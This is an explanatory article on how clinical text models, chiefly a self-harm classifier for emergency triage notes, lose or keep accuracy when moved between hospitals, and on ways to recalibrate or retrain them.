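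The classifier performed worse at Latrobe, but AUROC and specificity alone would not have shown it. About 1,700 of every 100,000 Latrobe notes describe self-harm. The classifier finds 1,241 of these and misses 459. At a PPV of 0.71 it flags 1,748 notes in all, so 507 flags are false alarms. With its Melbourne sensitivity and specificity, it would have missed 357 cases and raised about 293 false alarms. False alarms are thus 73% more frequent at Latrobe, yet specificity fell only from 99.7% to 99.5%, and both figures round to 1.0. Latrobe sees about 32,000 patients aged nine or over each year, so its staff could expect roughly three missed cases and three false alarms a week.

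Prevalence can't explain the lower PPV. Self-harm is more common at Latrobe, so PPV there would have risen to 82% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Melbourne values. The classifier must be worse at distinguishing notes from cases and non-cases at Latrobe, so p(x|y), the distribution of texts among cases and among non-cases, must differ between the two hospitals.

The probabilities stayed well calibrated over the ten years as a whole. A classifier can stay well calibrated and still get worse at detection if it gives more notes middling probabilities, which can be accurate on average but don't clearly separate cases from non-cases.

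The classifier's performance in Melbourne appears to have declined only slightly since its first version, which had an AUPRC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the current version. *Detection of self-harm and suicidal ideation in emergency department triage notes* (Rozova, Witt and colleagues, 2021) reported 90% for both PPV and sensitivity for the first version, which can make the decline look much larger. The 90% may be an average over the two classes, since about 0.80 for self-harm notes and nearly 1.00 for all other notes average out at 0.90.

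### Counting cases at Latrobe

The classifier is mainly used to count cases, and the count is accurate if missed cases and false flags are equal in number. The number of flags is the number of true cases × sensitivity ÷ PPV. At Latrobe, sensitivity is 0.73 and PPV is 0.71, which gives a ratio of 1.03, so the classifier overcounts by only 3% over ten years.

That near-perfect balance was partly luck. *Portability of an artificial intelligence model for self-harm detection across hospital settings*, an earlier version of the same study, tested a classifier with 644 terms on the same Latrobe notes. In Melbourne its PPV was 0.81 and its sensitivity 0.80, so its counts there were accurate. At Latrobe its PPV was 0.57 and its sensitivity 0.83, so it overcounted cases by 46%. Yet its AUPRC at Latrobe was 0.77, almost the same as the newer classifier's 0.78. A health department therefore could not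 have used accurate counts in Melbourne or a similar AUPRC at Latrobe to determine which of the two classifiers would count Latrobe's cases correctly.

Performance at Latrobe also varied widely around the ten-year average. When Rozova and colleagues split the results by quarter, PPV dropped in early 2017 and did not recover until early 2019. Sensitivity was mostly below the Melbourne figure until mid-2015, then fell again in the second half of 2020 and kept falling. A quarter at Latrobe contains only about 135 self-harm cases, so chance alone can shift its sensitivity by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. However, chance is unlikely to explain two straight years of low PPV.

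As an invented example, suppose PPV falls to 0.60 while sensitivity stays at 0.73. The count is then 22% too high. If sensitivity falls to 0.60 and PPV stays at 0.71, the count is 15% too low. With errors like these, a health department could have mistaken changes partly caused by the classifier for a rise in self-harm in 2017 and 2018 and a fall from late 2020. Misreading the fall would be especially unfortunate because Robinson and colleagues wanted the monitoring system to measure the effect of the pandemic, among other things.

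Some of the swings coincide with changes in how staff wrote. Latrobe's notes became shorter during the pandemic, which left the classifier with less evidence. In April 2019 the hospital introduced new record software, and the vocabulary of its notes suddenly became more like Melbourne's. PPV recovered at about the same time, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

In Melbourne the quarterly results were steadier. PPV dipped in mid-2019 and sensitivity in the first half of 2020, and then both settled.

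### Different patients or different wording

Rozova and colleagues had built the cleaning step's dictionary from Melbourne's notes, so they first checked whether the step had failed on Latrobe's, and found that it had not. Before cleaning, fewer than half of the distinct words in the Latrobe notes also occurred in the cleaned Melbourne training notes. After cleaning, about three quarters did, much the same as for later notes from Melbourne.

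The researchers next compared how often the classifier's 1,931 terms occurred in the two hospitals' notes. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and treated values above 0.2 as a substantial shift. Latrobe's notes differed considerably from the Melbourne training notes in all ten years. "Panadol" (an Australian brand of paracetamol) and "etoh" (alcohol) were among the terms that contributed most to the difference in all 40 quarters. Terms such as "taken", "took" and "mg" also differed most in how strongly they influenced the classifier's scores. The researchers conclude that more of Latrobe's patients had swallowed medication, whether or not they meant to harm themselves, and that poisoning may be the more common method of self-harm there.

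The evidence for this is indirect, because it consists of word frequencies. Latrobe's notes are twice as long, so they may include more drug names and doses even if the patients are the same. Poisoning is also the most common method in Melbourne. For the three-hospital study by Chen and colleagues, a clinical psychologist read 1,016 self-harm notes from Royal Melbourne and classed 64.3% as overdose or self-poisoning. Someone would have to classify Latrobe's notes in the same way to establish that its share is higher.

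*Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the same research group, puts more weight on wording. The researchers sorted each hospital's self-harm notes from 2012–2017 into topics by meaning. Most topics at both hospitals were about methods, especially overdoses of particular drugs. Every topic at Latrobe had a close match in Melbourne, but ten Melbourne topics, including ones on hanging and psychosis, had no match at Latrobe.

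The words differed much more than the topics. Of the 472 single words that were important predictors of self-harm in Melbourne, 213 were also important at Latrobe. Of the 637 three-word phrases, 136 were. Phrases such as "recent relationship breakdown" and "recent social stressors" were important only in Melbourne, and "biba with police" (brought in by ambulance, with police) only at Latrobe. Chen, Conway and colleagues suggest that Melbourne's mental health team may have contributed to this difference. Any influence would be indirect, since nurses write the triage note when they first meet the patient.

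"Paracetamol" was an important predictor in Melbourne in most years but in no year at Latrobe, while "panadol" set Latrobe's notes apart in every quarter. This fits the wording explanation particularly well, since nurses at the two hospitals may use different names for the same tablets. The cleaning step turns "diaz" into "diazepam" but evidently leaves "panadol" unchanged.

If differences in wording caused the drop, better text cleaning could recover some of the lost accuracy without new labels. If Latrobe's patients harm themselves in different ways, the classifier needs more labelled examples of those cases. Both may be true, but wording looks like the larger cause, partly because another system, which uses a language model to extract evidence from the notes, lost almost no accuracy at Latrobe.

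### Notes the classifier got wrong

Rozova and colleagues publish several misclassified notes that show the classifier's weaknesses. In one, a patient had left hospital the day before, after suicidal thoughts and shallow cuts to the wrist, and a housemate had since seen them with a knife. The nurse wrote "no new lacerations" and listed a history of self-harm. The annotators labelled the note negative because it described no new act, but the classifier gave it a 0.99 probability of self-harm. It added up the terms associated with self-harm and could not connect them to an earlier visit.

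Rozova and colleagues tried a program that detects negation when they built the 2021 version, but it did not change the results. To help with this note, such a program would have had to link "no new" to the cuts and recognise that the other self-harm terms described the past.

Suicidal thoughts without an act of self-harm also cause false alarms. They account for 53 of the 227 false alarms in the held-out Melbourne notes (23%), and about 5% of the roughly 1,080 notes the classifier flagged in that test. The 2026 paper mistakenly reports the 23% as a share of all notes classified as self-harm.

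The missed cases show different weaknesses. One note misspelled "polypharmacy" (here, an overdose of several drugs) as "polupharmacy" and "agitated" as "agtiated". The cleaning step looks up misspellings in a fixed list that the researchers compiled from the Melbourne training notes, and these two were not on it. The classifier therefore had no strong evidence of self-harm and gave it a probability of 0.0012.

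In another missed case, the patient had taken "a lot of pain killers". The classifier had learned to associate self-harm with terms such as "overdose" and "od", not with everyday words like these. The cleaned note reads "aloe pain killers", probably because the spelling correction had changed "alot" to "aloe". The note also mentioned the "onset" of dizziness, which lowered the score further because nurses mostly use "onset" for ordinary medical complaints, and the final probability was 0.0002.

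The wrist laceration that scored 0.001 below the threshold is a much easier problem. A slightly lower threshold would have caught it, and so would a person checking borderline notes. Robinson and colleagues planned such a check for the monitoring system, in which two research assistants would independently review every low-confidence prediction.

Reviewing borderline cases would not catch the misspelled note or the one about painkillers, because the classifier wrongly gave both a score of 0.1 or lower. To find such cases, someone would have to read the notes with very low scores, which are nearly all of the notes.

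### Retraining on Latrobe's notes

Rozova and colleagues also tested whether local training data would restore the lost accuracy. They trained a new model on Latrobe's notes alone, starting with those from 2012 and adding one year at a time. It reached an AUPRC of 0.85, the original model's score in Melbourne, only when trained on all six years from 2012 to 2017.

They then added Latrobe's notes to the Melbourne training set year by year. The combined model's AUPRC never exceeded 0.81, which was 0.04 below that of the model trained on Latrobe alone. That gap is only a rough guide, because the figures come from cross-validation and the two experiments may have used different mixtures of notes for testing. Still, the combined model scored lower than each hospital's own model did on that hospital's notes, probably because the same term is stronger evidence of self-harm at one hospital than at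 the other, and training on both produces a compromise.

The local model's AUPRC of 0.85 also has a limit. Cross-validation mixed notes from all six years, so the model was always tested on notes from periods it had trained on. The score does not show how well a Latrobe model would have performed on the shorter notes of 2020 without training on notes from that period.

Labelling enough notes to retrain the model takes a lot of time, although probably less than Rozova and colleagues state. They estimate 6,320 person-hours for six years of Latrobe data. But Chen, Conway and colleagues count 171,170 Latrobe notes for 2012–2017, which would take about 3,400 hours at 20 hours per 1,000 notes. At the same rate, 6,320 hours would cover 316,000 notes, almost exactly the number in the full ten years, so Rozova and colleagues probably used the ten-year total by mistake.

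Even the lower figure is about two years of full-time work for one trained annotator. That work would produce around 2,900 examples of self-harm, at more than an hour each, for a model that would serve a single hospital.

### Surveillance and clinical use

Rozova and colleagues conclude that the classifier can reliably track the share of emergency patients who have harmed themselves, and the Victorian monitoring system already uses it. The evidence is good in Melbourne, where the classifier stayed accurate for four years after the training period. It is weaker at Latrobe, where the ten-year total is nearly right but the quarterly swings mean that a sudden change in the count could come from the classifier. Someone should check a sample of notes before treating such a change as a change in self-harm. The researchers call performance at Latrobe unstable and recommend continued monitoring and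 tuning on local data.

The researchers do not consider the classifier ready for clinical use at either hospital. The earlier version of the study described the model as good enough for "potential clinical uses" in Melbourne, although the model's PPV and sensitivity on the later Melbourne notes were both 0.76, practically the same as in the final paper. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, since a classifier with that sensitivity misses about one self-harm patient in four.

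Rozova and colleagues say the classifier must get better at distinguishing self-harm from other presentations, especially suicidal thoughts, before it is used clinically. Hospitals would also have to study how their emergency staff work, decide how to show them the predictions and plan for errors. The researchers propose a silent trial, in which the classifier runs on live patient data but staff do not see its output, and then a randomised controlled trial at a single hospital.

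## How much accuracy other text models lose at new hospitals

The self-harm classifier's AUPRC fell from 0.84 at Melbourne to 0.78 at Latrobe. Some other clinical text models have lost almost no accuracy at a second hospital, and some have lost far more. These losses are hard to compare directly because researchers use different measures, and some report results only from the new hospital, so the loss can't be calculated. The same drop in a score can also mean a different increase in errors. If AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.92, the share of pairs (one case, one non-case) that the model ranks wrongly nearly triples, from 3% to 8%. If it falls from 0.75 to 0.70, that share rises by only a fifth, from 25% to 30%.

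### Detecting what a note records

One of the best results is for identifying heart failure. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 1,400 notes from each of two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. Annotators marked whether the writer of each note affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on counts of key phrases, diagnosis codes and prescribed drugs.

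The model had an AUROC of 0.968 when trained at Beth Israel and tested at Massachusetts General, the same as a model trained and tested on both hospitals' notes together. When trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel, it had an AUROC of 0.927. Nearly all of the model's accuracy came from the text, since a model using only the notes reached 0.964 on the combined data and one using only the codes reached 0.646.

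The phrases with the most weight were "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", which doctors at either hospital would write. "CHF father" counted against the diagnosis because it usually meant family history. Local habits did cause some errors. For example, the model flagged notes that contained a standard pre-operative instruction to "tell your doctor if you have CHF".

The conditions were favourable, though. Both are academic hospitals in the same city, every note contained a heart-related keyword, and about 31% of the notes were positive. Sumsion and colleagues estimate an error rate of 1.6% in the general hospital population, but they mistakenly averaged the error rates of four patient groups using weights that add up to 0.21 instead of 1. Weighting by the group sizes they report gives 8.5%. The true rate is probably lower, since many ordinary patients' notes never mention the heart.

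For models that read epilepsy notes, a different author can matter more than a different hospital. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania trained language models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists to judge whether a patient was seizure-free and to pick out the text giving seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure. On specialists' notes from the University of Michigan, the models picked out text about as well as at Pennsylvania. Their agreement with a human reader was 0.89 for frequency, compared with 0.90 at Pennsylvania, and 0.87 for date, compared with 0.88. Agreement on whether the patient was seizure-free fell by 0.12.

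At Pennsylvania itself, that agreement fell by 0.17 on notes by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy, and by 0.29 on notes by doctors outside neurology. Two annotators agreed on the neurologists' notes as often as on the specialists' notes, so the neurologists' notes were no harder for people to interpret. But annotators could not tell from 35% of the non-neurologists' notes whether the patient was seizure-free, compared with 8% of the specialists' notes. A cardiologist, for example, may mention epilepsy in one line of a long note about something else.

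The Michigan notes had different headings, so the researchers first had to change the step that finds the relevant passage. Even then, only 85% of the passages contained all the correct information. One person judged the Michigan output while able to see the models' answers, which tends to produce generous scores.

### Suicidality tools exchanged between London and New York

In *Portability of natural language processing methods to detect suicidality from clinical text* (Cusick, Velupillai and colleagues, 2022), teams at King's College London and Weill Cornell Medicine in New York each ran the other's rule-based tool, unchanged, on their own labelled notes. Both tools search for terms such as "suicidal" and then for modifiers such as "denies" that cancel them. The London team used 4,911 documents about adolescents with autism, and the New York team used 837 notes about 30 patients from a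 group with depression.

The London team supplied a short and a long list of modifiers. The table shows the F1 score, averaged over positive and negative notes.

| Tool | London notes | New York notes |
|---|---|---|
| London, 44 modifiers | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| London, 248 modifiers | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| New York, 108 modifiers | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The London tool's long list scored 0.32 lower in New York, while its short list lost nothing. Cusick and colleagues summarise the loss as 0.85 to 0.68, but that compares the long list in London with the short list in New York. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two New York scores, but its error analysis supports the order used here.) As with the influenza program from Utah, the version with the most local knowledge scored highest at its original site and lowest at the new one.

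Prevalence also affected the results, since 62.5% of the documents were positive in London, compared with 16% in New York. The short list's PPV fell from 0.74 to 0.39, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, the lower prevalence would have reduced it to 0.25. The tool therefore separated positive from negative notes better in New York than in London.

The two teams also defined suicidality differently. The London team counted past and present episodes, while the New York team counted only current ones, which explains 45 of the London tool's 177 false alarms in New York. The London tool also did not recognize the abbreviation "SI" (suicidal ideation), which caused about 20 of its 29 misses. The New York tool did not search for phrases like "kill himself", which caused 529 of its 1,119 misses in London.

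Cusick and colleagues class 65 of the London tool's 206 errors and 587 of the New York tool's 1,398 as expected, because they follow from differences like these. When those errors are excluded, both tools score 0.83. This score is useful for planning repairs, because a missing phrase is easy to add. But it is a poor guide to how the tools would perform as delivered, because an expected error can still mean missing a patient who talks of killing himself.

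### Grading doctors' reasoning

Judging how well a note is argued is the task furthest from a plain statement of fact. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) graded trainee doctors' admission notes at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. One of their models, developed at NYU, extracts the diagnoses in a note and any wording that ranks them, then uses simple counting rules to assign a low, middle or high grade. Its F1 scores for the three grades were 0.83, 0.78 and 0.75 at NYU and 0.75, 0.71 and 0.76 at Cincinnati. This is a small loss for a model that depends on how people write, although the researchers had to isolate the relevant section of the notes differently at each site.

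A language model that graded the explanation of the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.81 at NYU and 0.72 at Cincinnati. The 95% confidence interval for the Cincinnati result runs from 0.51 to 0.93, so the true AUROC there could be anywhere from near chance to higher than at NYU. It is unclear from the paper whether the 0.72 was measured before or after further training on Cincinnati's notes. NYU's own language model performed best overall at NYU, but Cincinnati never tested it because the contract for sharing it was still pending.

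### Predicting what happens next

Prediction models usually combine notes with structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 284,302 ward patients at the University of Chicago and tested them on 248,055 at the University of Wisconsin. The models estimated the chance of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. To reduce differences in wording, software first converted the notes into codes for medical concepts, so that "headache" had the same code at both hospitals.

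The models performed respectably at the Wisconsin hospital, whose data they had not been trained on, but the text contributed little. Their AUROCs were between 0.859 and 0.870, and a model without any notes also had 0.870. AUPRC varied more, from 0.158 to 0.208 depending on how the researchers represented the concepts, but the model without notes had 0.199, so most ways of adding text did not improve it. When a model flagged the 5% of observations with the highest scores, about 12% of the flags were correct and the model caught about half of the deteriorations.

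Notes helped more in predicting kidney injury after surgery. In *Development and external validation of multimodal postoperative acute kidney injury risk* (2023), Karway, Koyner and colleagues trained models on 61,257 admissions at Loyola University Medical Center, near Chicago, and tested them on 77,132 in Wisconsin, again using concept codes. The best model had an AUROC in Wisconsin of 0.82 with notes and 0.79 without. At a specificity of 73%, sensitivity was 75% with notes and 68% without. Only 2% of the Wisconsin patients had the outcome, so even with notes, about 95% of the flags at that threshold would be false alarms.

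The two studies reach different conclusions about calibration, partly because they measured it differently. Kotula and colleagues call their models well calibrated because of their Brier scores of 0.011–0.012. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Their figures imply that about 1.2% of observations came before a deterioration. A model that gave every observation a probability of 1.2% would also score 0.012, so the scores are hardly any evidence that the models are well calibrated.

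Karway and colleagues fitted calibration curves, and none of their models passed a statistical test of calibration. With so many patients, such a test detects even trivial errors. For the model that ranked patients best, the published intercept and slope imply that patients given a 2% risk actually had a risk of about 2.5%, a difference few doctors would notice. For a logistic regression using raw concept counts, they imply that patients given a 2% risk actually had a risk of about 0.1%, a sixteenfold error. That model's AUROC was 0.77, not far below the others, so checking only the ranking would have missed the error.

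Suicide attempts are rarer, and the results for predicting them are more mixed. The models tested across sites work mainly from coded records, so their results are only a rough guide to how text models transfer. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied a leading model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, to over 750,000 patient encounters at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. They conclude that existing models "did not generalize well". Simpler machine learning did significantly better than deep learning on most measures, though deep learning had higher sensitivity.

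Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two published models on 16,835 adults. For attempts within 90 days, one model had an AUROC of 0.81, clearly better than the existing screening procedure's 0.66, while the other was barely better at 0.68. This comparison is more useful to a hospital than how much accuracy a model has lost since development, because a model that has lost accuracy may still be more accurate than current practice.

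Even within one organisation, settings can differ too much for a single calibration to suit them all. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a suicide risk model live on 77,973 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*). It performed well in nonpsychiatric settings but not equally well everywhere, and the researchers recommend recalibrating and updating such models before using them in new settings.

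In *External validation and updating of a statistical civilian-based suicide risk model*, Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues tested a civilian model on data from 260,583 service members in US Navy primary care. The imported model had an AUROC of 0.77 and poor calibration. Retraining on Navy data raised the AUROC to 0.92 and the AUPRC from 0.004 to 0.66, but these gains did not hold when the researchers tested for change over time. In that test, the AUROC was 0.75 and the AUPRC 0.003, no better than the imported model. The researchers suggest that importing a model may spare these clinics the cost of developing one.

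### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of a prediction model at a new hospital involved mostly structured data. Epic, a major American supplier of hospital record software, developed a sepsis model on records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76–0.83, but the model's AUROC in Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold, it flagged 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its flags were correct.

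STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These orders are a shortcut of the kind described earlier, since a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

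A sepsis model trained on data from three health systems has a better chance of transferring than a text model trained at one hospital. Yet Michigan's result shows that developing a model at several sites doesn't guarantee transfer, particularly if the label depends on what doctors did.

### Four hospitals in New York

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, compared four hospitals within one New York health system. Their language model first learned to fill in hidden words in about 7.2 million of the system's notes. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 161,773 labelled admission notes from all four hospitals to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days of discharge. For each prediction, the model used at most 512 tokens of a note written near the start of the stay.

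The table shows results for new patients admitted in the second half of 2021, after the training period. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's guesses of hidden words are, and a value of 3 roughly means choosing among three equally likely words.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
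|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training notes | 102,275 | 51,545 | 4,502 | 3,451 |
| Readmission rate | 14.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| AUROC, shared model | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.512 |
| AUROC, local fine-tuning | 0.740 | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.572 |
| Calibration error, shared model | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Calibration error, local fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Median perplexity | 3.07 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

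The shared model performed close to chance at Hospital 4, even though its perplexity there was no higher than at the other hospitals. Perplexity and text similarity have the same limits as guides to accuracy.

All four hospitals had contributed training notes, so the fall in AUROC from 0.746 to 0.512 does not show how much accuracy the model would lose at a new hospital. At Hospital 4, its AUROC was 0.709 on a random sample of notes from the same years as the training data, and it dropped to 0.512 only with later patients.

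Part of the gap may come from the random split. The researchers divided notes, not patients, so the training and test sets could contain different admissions of the same patient. The model had also been trained to fill in words using many of these patients' notes, but none from the later patients. However, Hospital 3 had the same advantages in the random test, and its AUROC fell only from 0.712 to 0.699, so something else must have gone wrong at Hospital 4.

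Hospital 4's results are hard to explain because it had few patients. The study's totals imply about 20,600 later notes. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of those as it did of the training notes, it had about 440, with about 63 readmissions. In a sample that small, chance could move its AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction. That is too little to explain the drop from 0.709 to 0.512, but it could explain the rise to 0.572 after local fine-tuning.

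Local fine-tuning, which trained a separate model on each hospital's own notes, had little effect on ranking outside Hospital 4. It raised AUROC by 0.017 at Hospital 3 and 0.002 at Hospital 2, and slightly lowered it at Hospital 1. Rahman and colleagues report gains of 0.25% to 11.74%, but these are relative changes, and the largest is the uncertain gain at Hospital 4. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on calibration. At Hospital 3, the average error fell from 27 percentage points to 8. The shared model's probabilities had been poor at every hospital. Even at the one that supplied most of the data, they were off by an average of 21 points for an event that happened to 15% of patients.

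The researchers also tried adding notes from the other hospitals that resembled those of Hospitals 3 and 4. At Hospital 4, this raised AUROC from 0.709 to 0.748 on the random sample but lowered it from 0.512 to 0.500 on later patients. A hospital that tested only on a random split would have adopted the method. Training separate models for clusters of similar patients also failed, lowering AUROC at three of the four hospitals.

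The number of training notes explains less of the difference in accuracy between hospitals than the table suggests. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, the model still did better at Hospital 1. And Hospital 3 had only about a thousand more notes than Hospital 4.

The shared model's AUROC also varied by patient group. It was 0.808 for patients aged 18–35, 0.648 for those over 60, and 0.581 for those with the most severe chronic illness. Ranking patients by risk is harder within the older and sicker groups because most of their members are at fairly high risk. The model could therefore have a lower AUROC at a hospital with older, sicker patients, even if it handled each patient as well as before.

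### What separates small losses from large ones

Models lost the least accuracy when the note stated the answer in words that doctors everywhere use. "CHF" meant heart failure at both Boston hospitals, and a date of last seizure looked much the same in Michigan as in Pennsylvania. Models lost more when they had to weigh several statements, as in deciding whether a patient was currently seizure-free, or when the two hospitals disagreed about what to count. The suicidality tools showed that a difference in definitions can reduce accuracy even when the text is explicit.

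A hospital's follow-up care can also change the outcome a model predicts, but prediction models don't always lose much accuracy at a new hospital. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of models for intensive care, mostly using structured data. One model's AUROC fell from 0.902 in internal validation to 0.889 in external validation, and another's rose from 0.940 to 0.951. Others fell from 0.853 to 0.755 and from 0.787 to 0.656. These models all predict kidney injury, so the outcome alone can't determine how well a model transfers.

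Ranking generally held up better than calibration. One would expect this if the same things make patients sick everywhere but the overall rate of the outcome differs. The kidney model from Loyola could still rank Wisconsin's patients sensibly, and Karway and colleagues suggest using it to direct attention to those at highest risk even without reliable probabilities. That works if a hospital has a fixed number of places, say for extra monitoring, but not if staff are supposed to act whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

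The amount of local data seems to matter less than the other factors, at least for detection. The heart failure model needed no notes from the second hospital. For prediction, a few thousand local notes greatly improved calibration at Hospital 3 but had no reliable effect on ranking at Hospital 4. The Navy study shows why any such gain should be tested on later patients before anyone believes it.

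### Results that nobody publishes

These studies are probably not a fair sample. Of the 47 kidney injury studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, only 14 included external validation, and the reviewers judged 44 to have a high risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that external validation is even rarer for self-harm and suicide models. Nobody knows how the untested models would have performed, and some developers may have tested theirs at a second hospital but left out a poor result.

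Even moderate selection would have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose that AUROC losses across many transfers average 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that researchers publish only the half with the smaller losses. The published losses would average about 0.03.

The choice of hospitals also favours good results. Developers usually test a model at a hospital where they have colleagues, and these tend to be academic centres with research staff and well-kept data. Few test sites are regional hospitals like Latrobe. Wisconsin was the new hospital for both the ward model and the kidney model, and the same Wisconsin researcher was the corresponding author of both papers, so the papers are not really independent evidence.

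Selection can also make losses look too large. A team with no stake in a famous commercial product has a more interesting paper if the product fails, so the Epic result may be worse than average for tools of its kind. But most text models are built and tested by the same researchers, and for those the published losses are more likely to be too small than too large.

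## Adapting a model to a new hospital

A hospital that adopts another hospital's classifier can use it unchanged, adjust its scores or retrain it. The choice depends largely on how many of its own notes the hospital can label. Finding 100 self-harm cases among randomly chosen notes takes about 140 hours at the Melbourne annotators' pace.

### Changes that need few or no labels

Using the model unchanged requires no labels from the new hospital, and it worked well enough for heart failure in Boston. Some repairs to the text also need no labels. Someone who knows the local notes can restore lost line breaks, or add "panadol" to the dictionary as another name for paracetamol. These repairs can improve the model's ranking of notes by turning unfamiliar text back into terms the model has learned. They don't help when a phrase the model has learned means something else at the new hospital.

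A hospital can also reset the threshold to suit its staff. If they have time to review five notes a day, it can choose a threshold that flags five a day. This sets the workload, but without labelled notes the hospital can't tell how many of the five are true cases or how many cases the model missed. It needs those labels to balance misses against false alarms, and even then a new threshold only trades sensitivity for PPV or the reverse.

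If the hospitals differ only in how common self-harm is (label shift), there is an exact correction for the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a note with text x is a true case are

odds = [p(x|y = 1) ÷ p(x|y = 0)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

where π is the prevalence. Under label shift the first bracket is the same at both hospitals, so only the second has to change:

new odds = old odds × [π_new ÷ (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old ÷ (1 − π_old)]

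If the self-harm model moves from a hospital with a prevalence of 1.4% to one with 0.5%, the prevalence odds fall from 0.0142 to 0.0050, a ratio of 0.354. The invented note about the cut wrist had a probability of 0.70, or odds of 2.33. Multiplying those odds by 0.354 gives 0.83, or a probability of 0.45. If the new hospital keeps the threshold at 0.32 on the corrected scale, it flags only notes that the original model scored above 0.57, so it gets fewer false alarms but misses more cases than it would with uncorrected scores.

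The hospital has to know its own prevalence to do this, and diagnosis codes are a poor guide because they miss most self-harm. In principle, it can work out the prevalence from the model's flags. If q is the share of notes flagged, then

π = [q − (1 − Sp)] ÷ [Se − (1 − Sp)]

At the hospital with 0.5% prevalence, the model flags 694 notes per 100,000, and the formula gives (0.00694 − 0.003) ÷ (0.79 − 0.003), which is 0.5%. But the formula works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they didn't at Latrobe. The Melbourne classifier flags 1,748 of every 100,000 notes at Latrobe. With Melbourne's sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a prevalence of 1.84%, which is further from the true figure of 1.7% than the uncorrected share of flagged notes, 1.75%.

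### Recalibration

When the hospitals differ in more than prevalence, labelled local notes can show how far the probabilities are off. The usual correction works on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

The hospital finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to its labelled notes, with logit(p_old) as the only input. The intercept, a, moves all the predictions up or down, and the slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. The prevalence correction is a special case in which b is 1 and a is ln(0.354), or −1.04.

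A slope below 1 means the original predictions were too extreme. This can happen when the terms the model relies on are weaker evidence at the new hospital. Suppose the fit gives an intercept of a = −0.5 and a slope of b = 0.7. A prediction of 0.95 then becomes 0.83 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.52, while a prediction of 0.01 rises to 0.02. This method is often called Platt scaling. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, which can correct more irregular distortions than a straight line can but usually requires more labels.

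Accurate probabilities also let the hospital set its threshold by weighing harms, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend.

Neither the prevalence correction nor recalibration restores lost ranking ability, because each applies a single increasing function to every score, which keeps the notes in the same order. The Melbourne classifier gave 0.99 to a note about an earlier injury and 0.0012 to a real case with a misspelled key word. The prevalence correction above would change these scores to 0.97 and 0.0004, leaving the wrong note far ahead. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the notes, so neither changes for a given set of notes. (Isotonic regression can create ties, but it never reverses two notes.) Ranking the two notes correctly requires changing the model or the text it receives.

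### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model can learn local phrases or a different definition of the condition. The number of notes required depends on how informative each one is. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested four medical language models (GatorTron, BioMegatron, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on notes from a hospital network in Pakistan. When the models were fine-tuned only on public, mostly American datasets, their F1 scores for extracting medical concepts were at least 15% lower on the Pakistani notes than on the public test notes. Fine-tuning on local notes raised the scores by 7.5–15%.

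The team labelled only 200 local notes and held back a fifth of them for testing. The labels covered about 140,000 words and word pieces, so each note contained hundreds of examples. Two hundred notes may be too few for a small hospital that wants a model to find rare cases, since a random sample of 200 triage notes would contain about three cases of self-harm.

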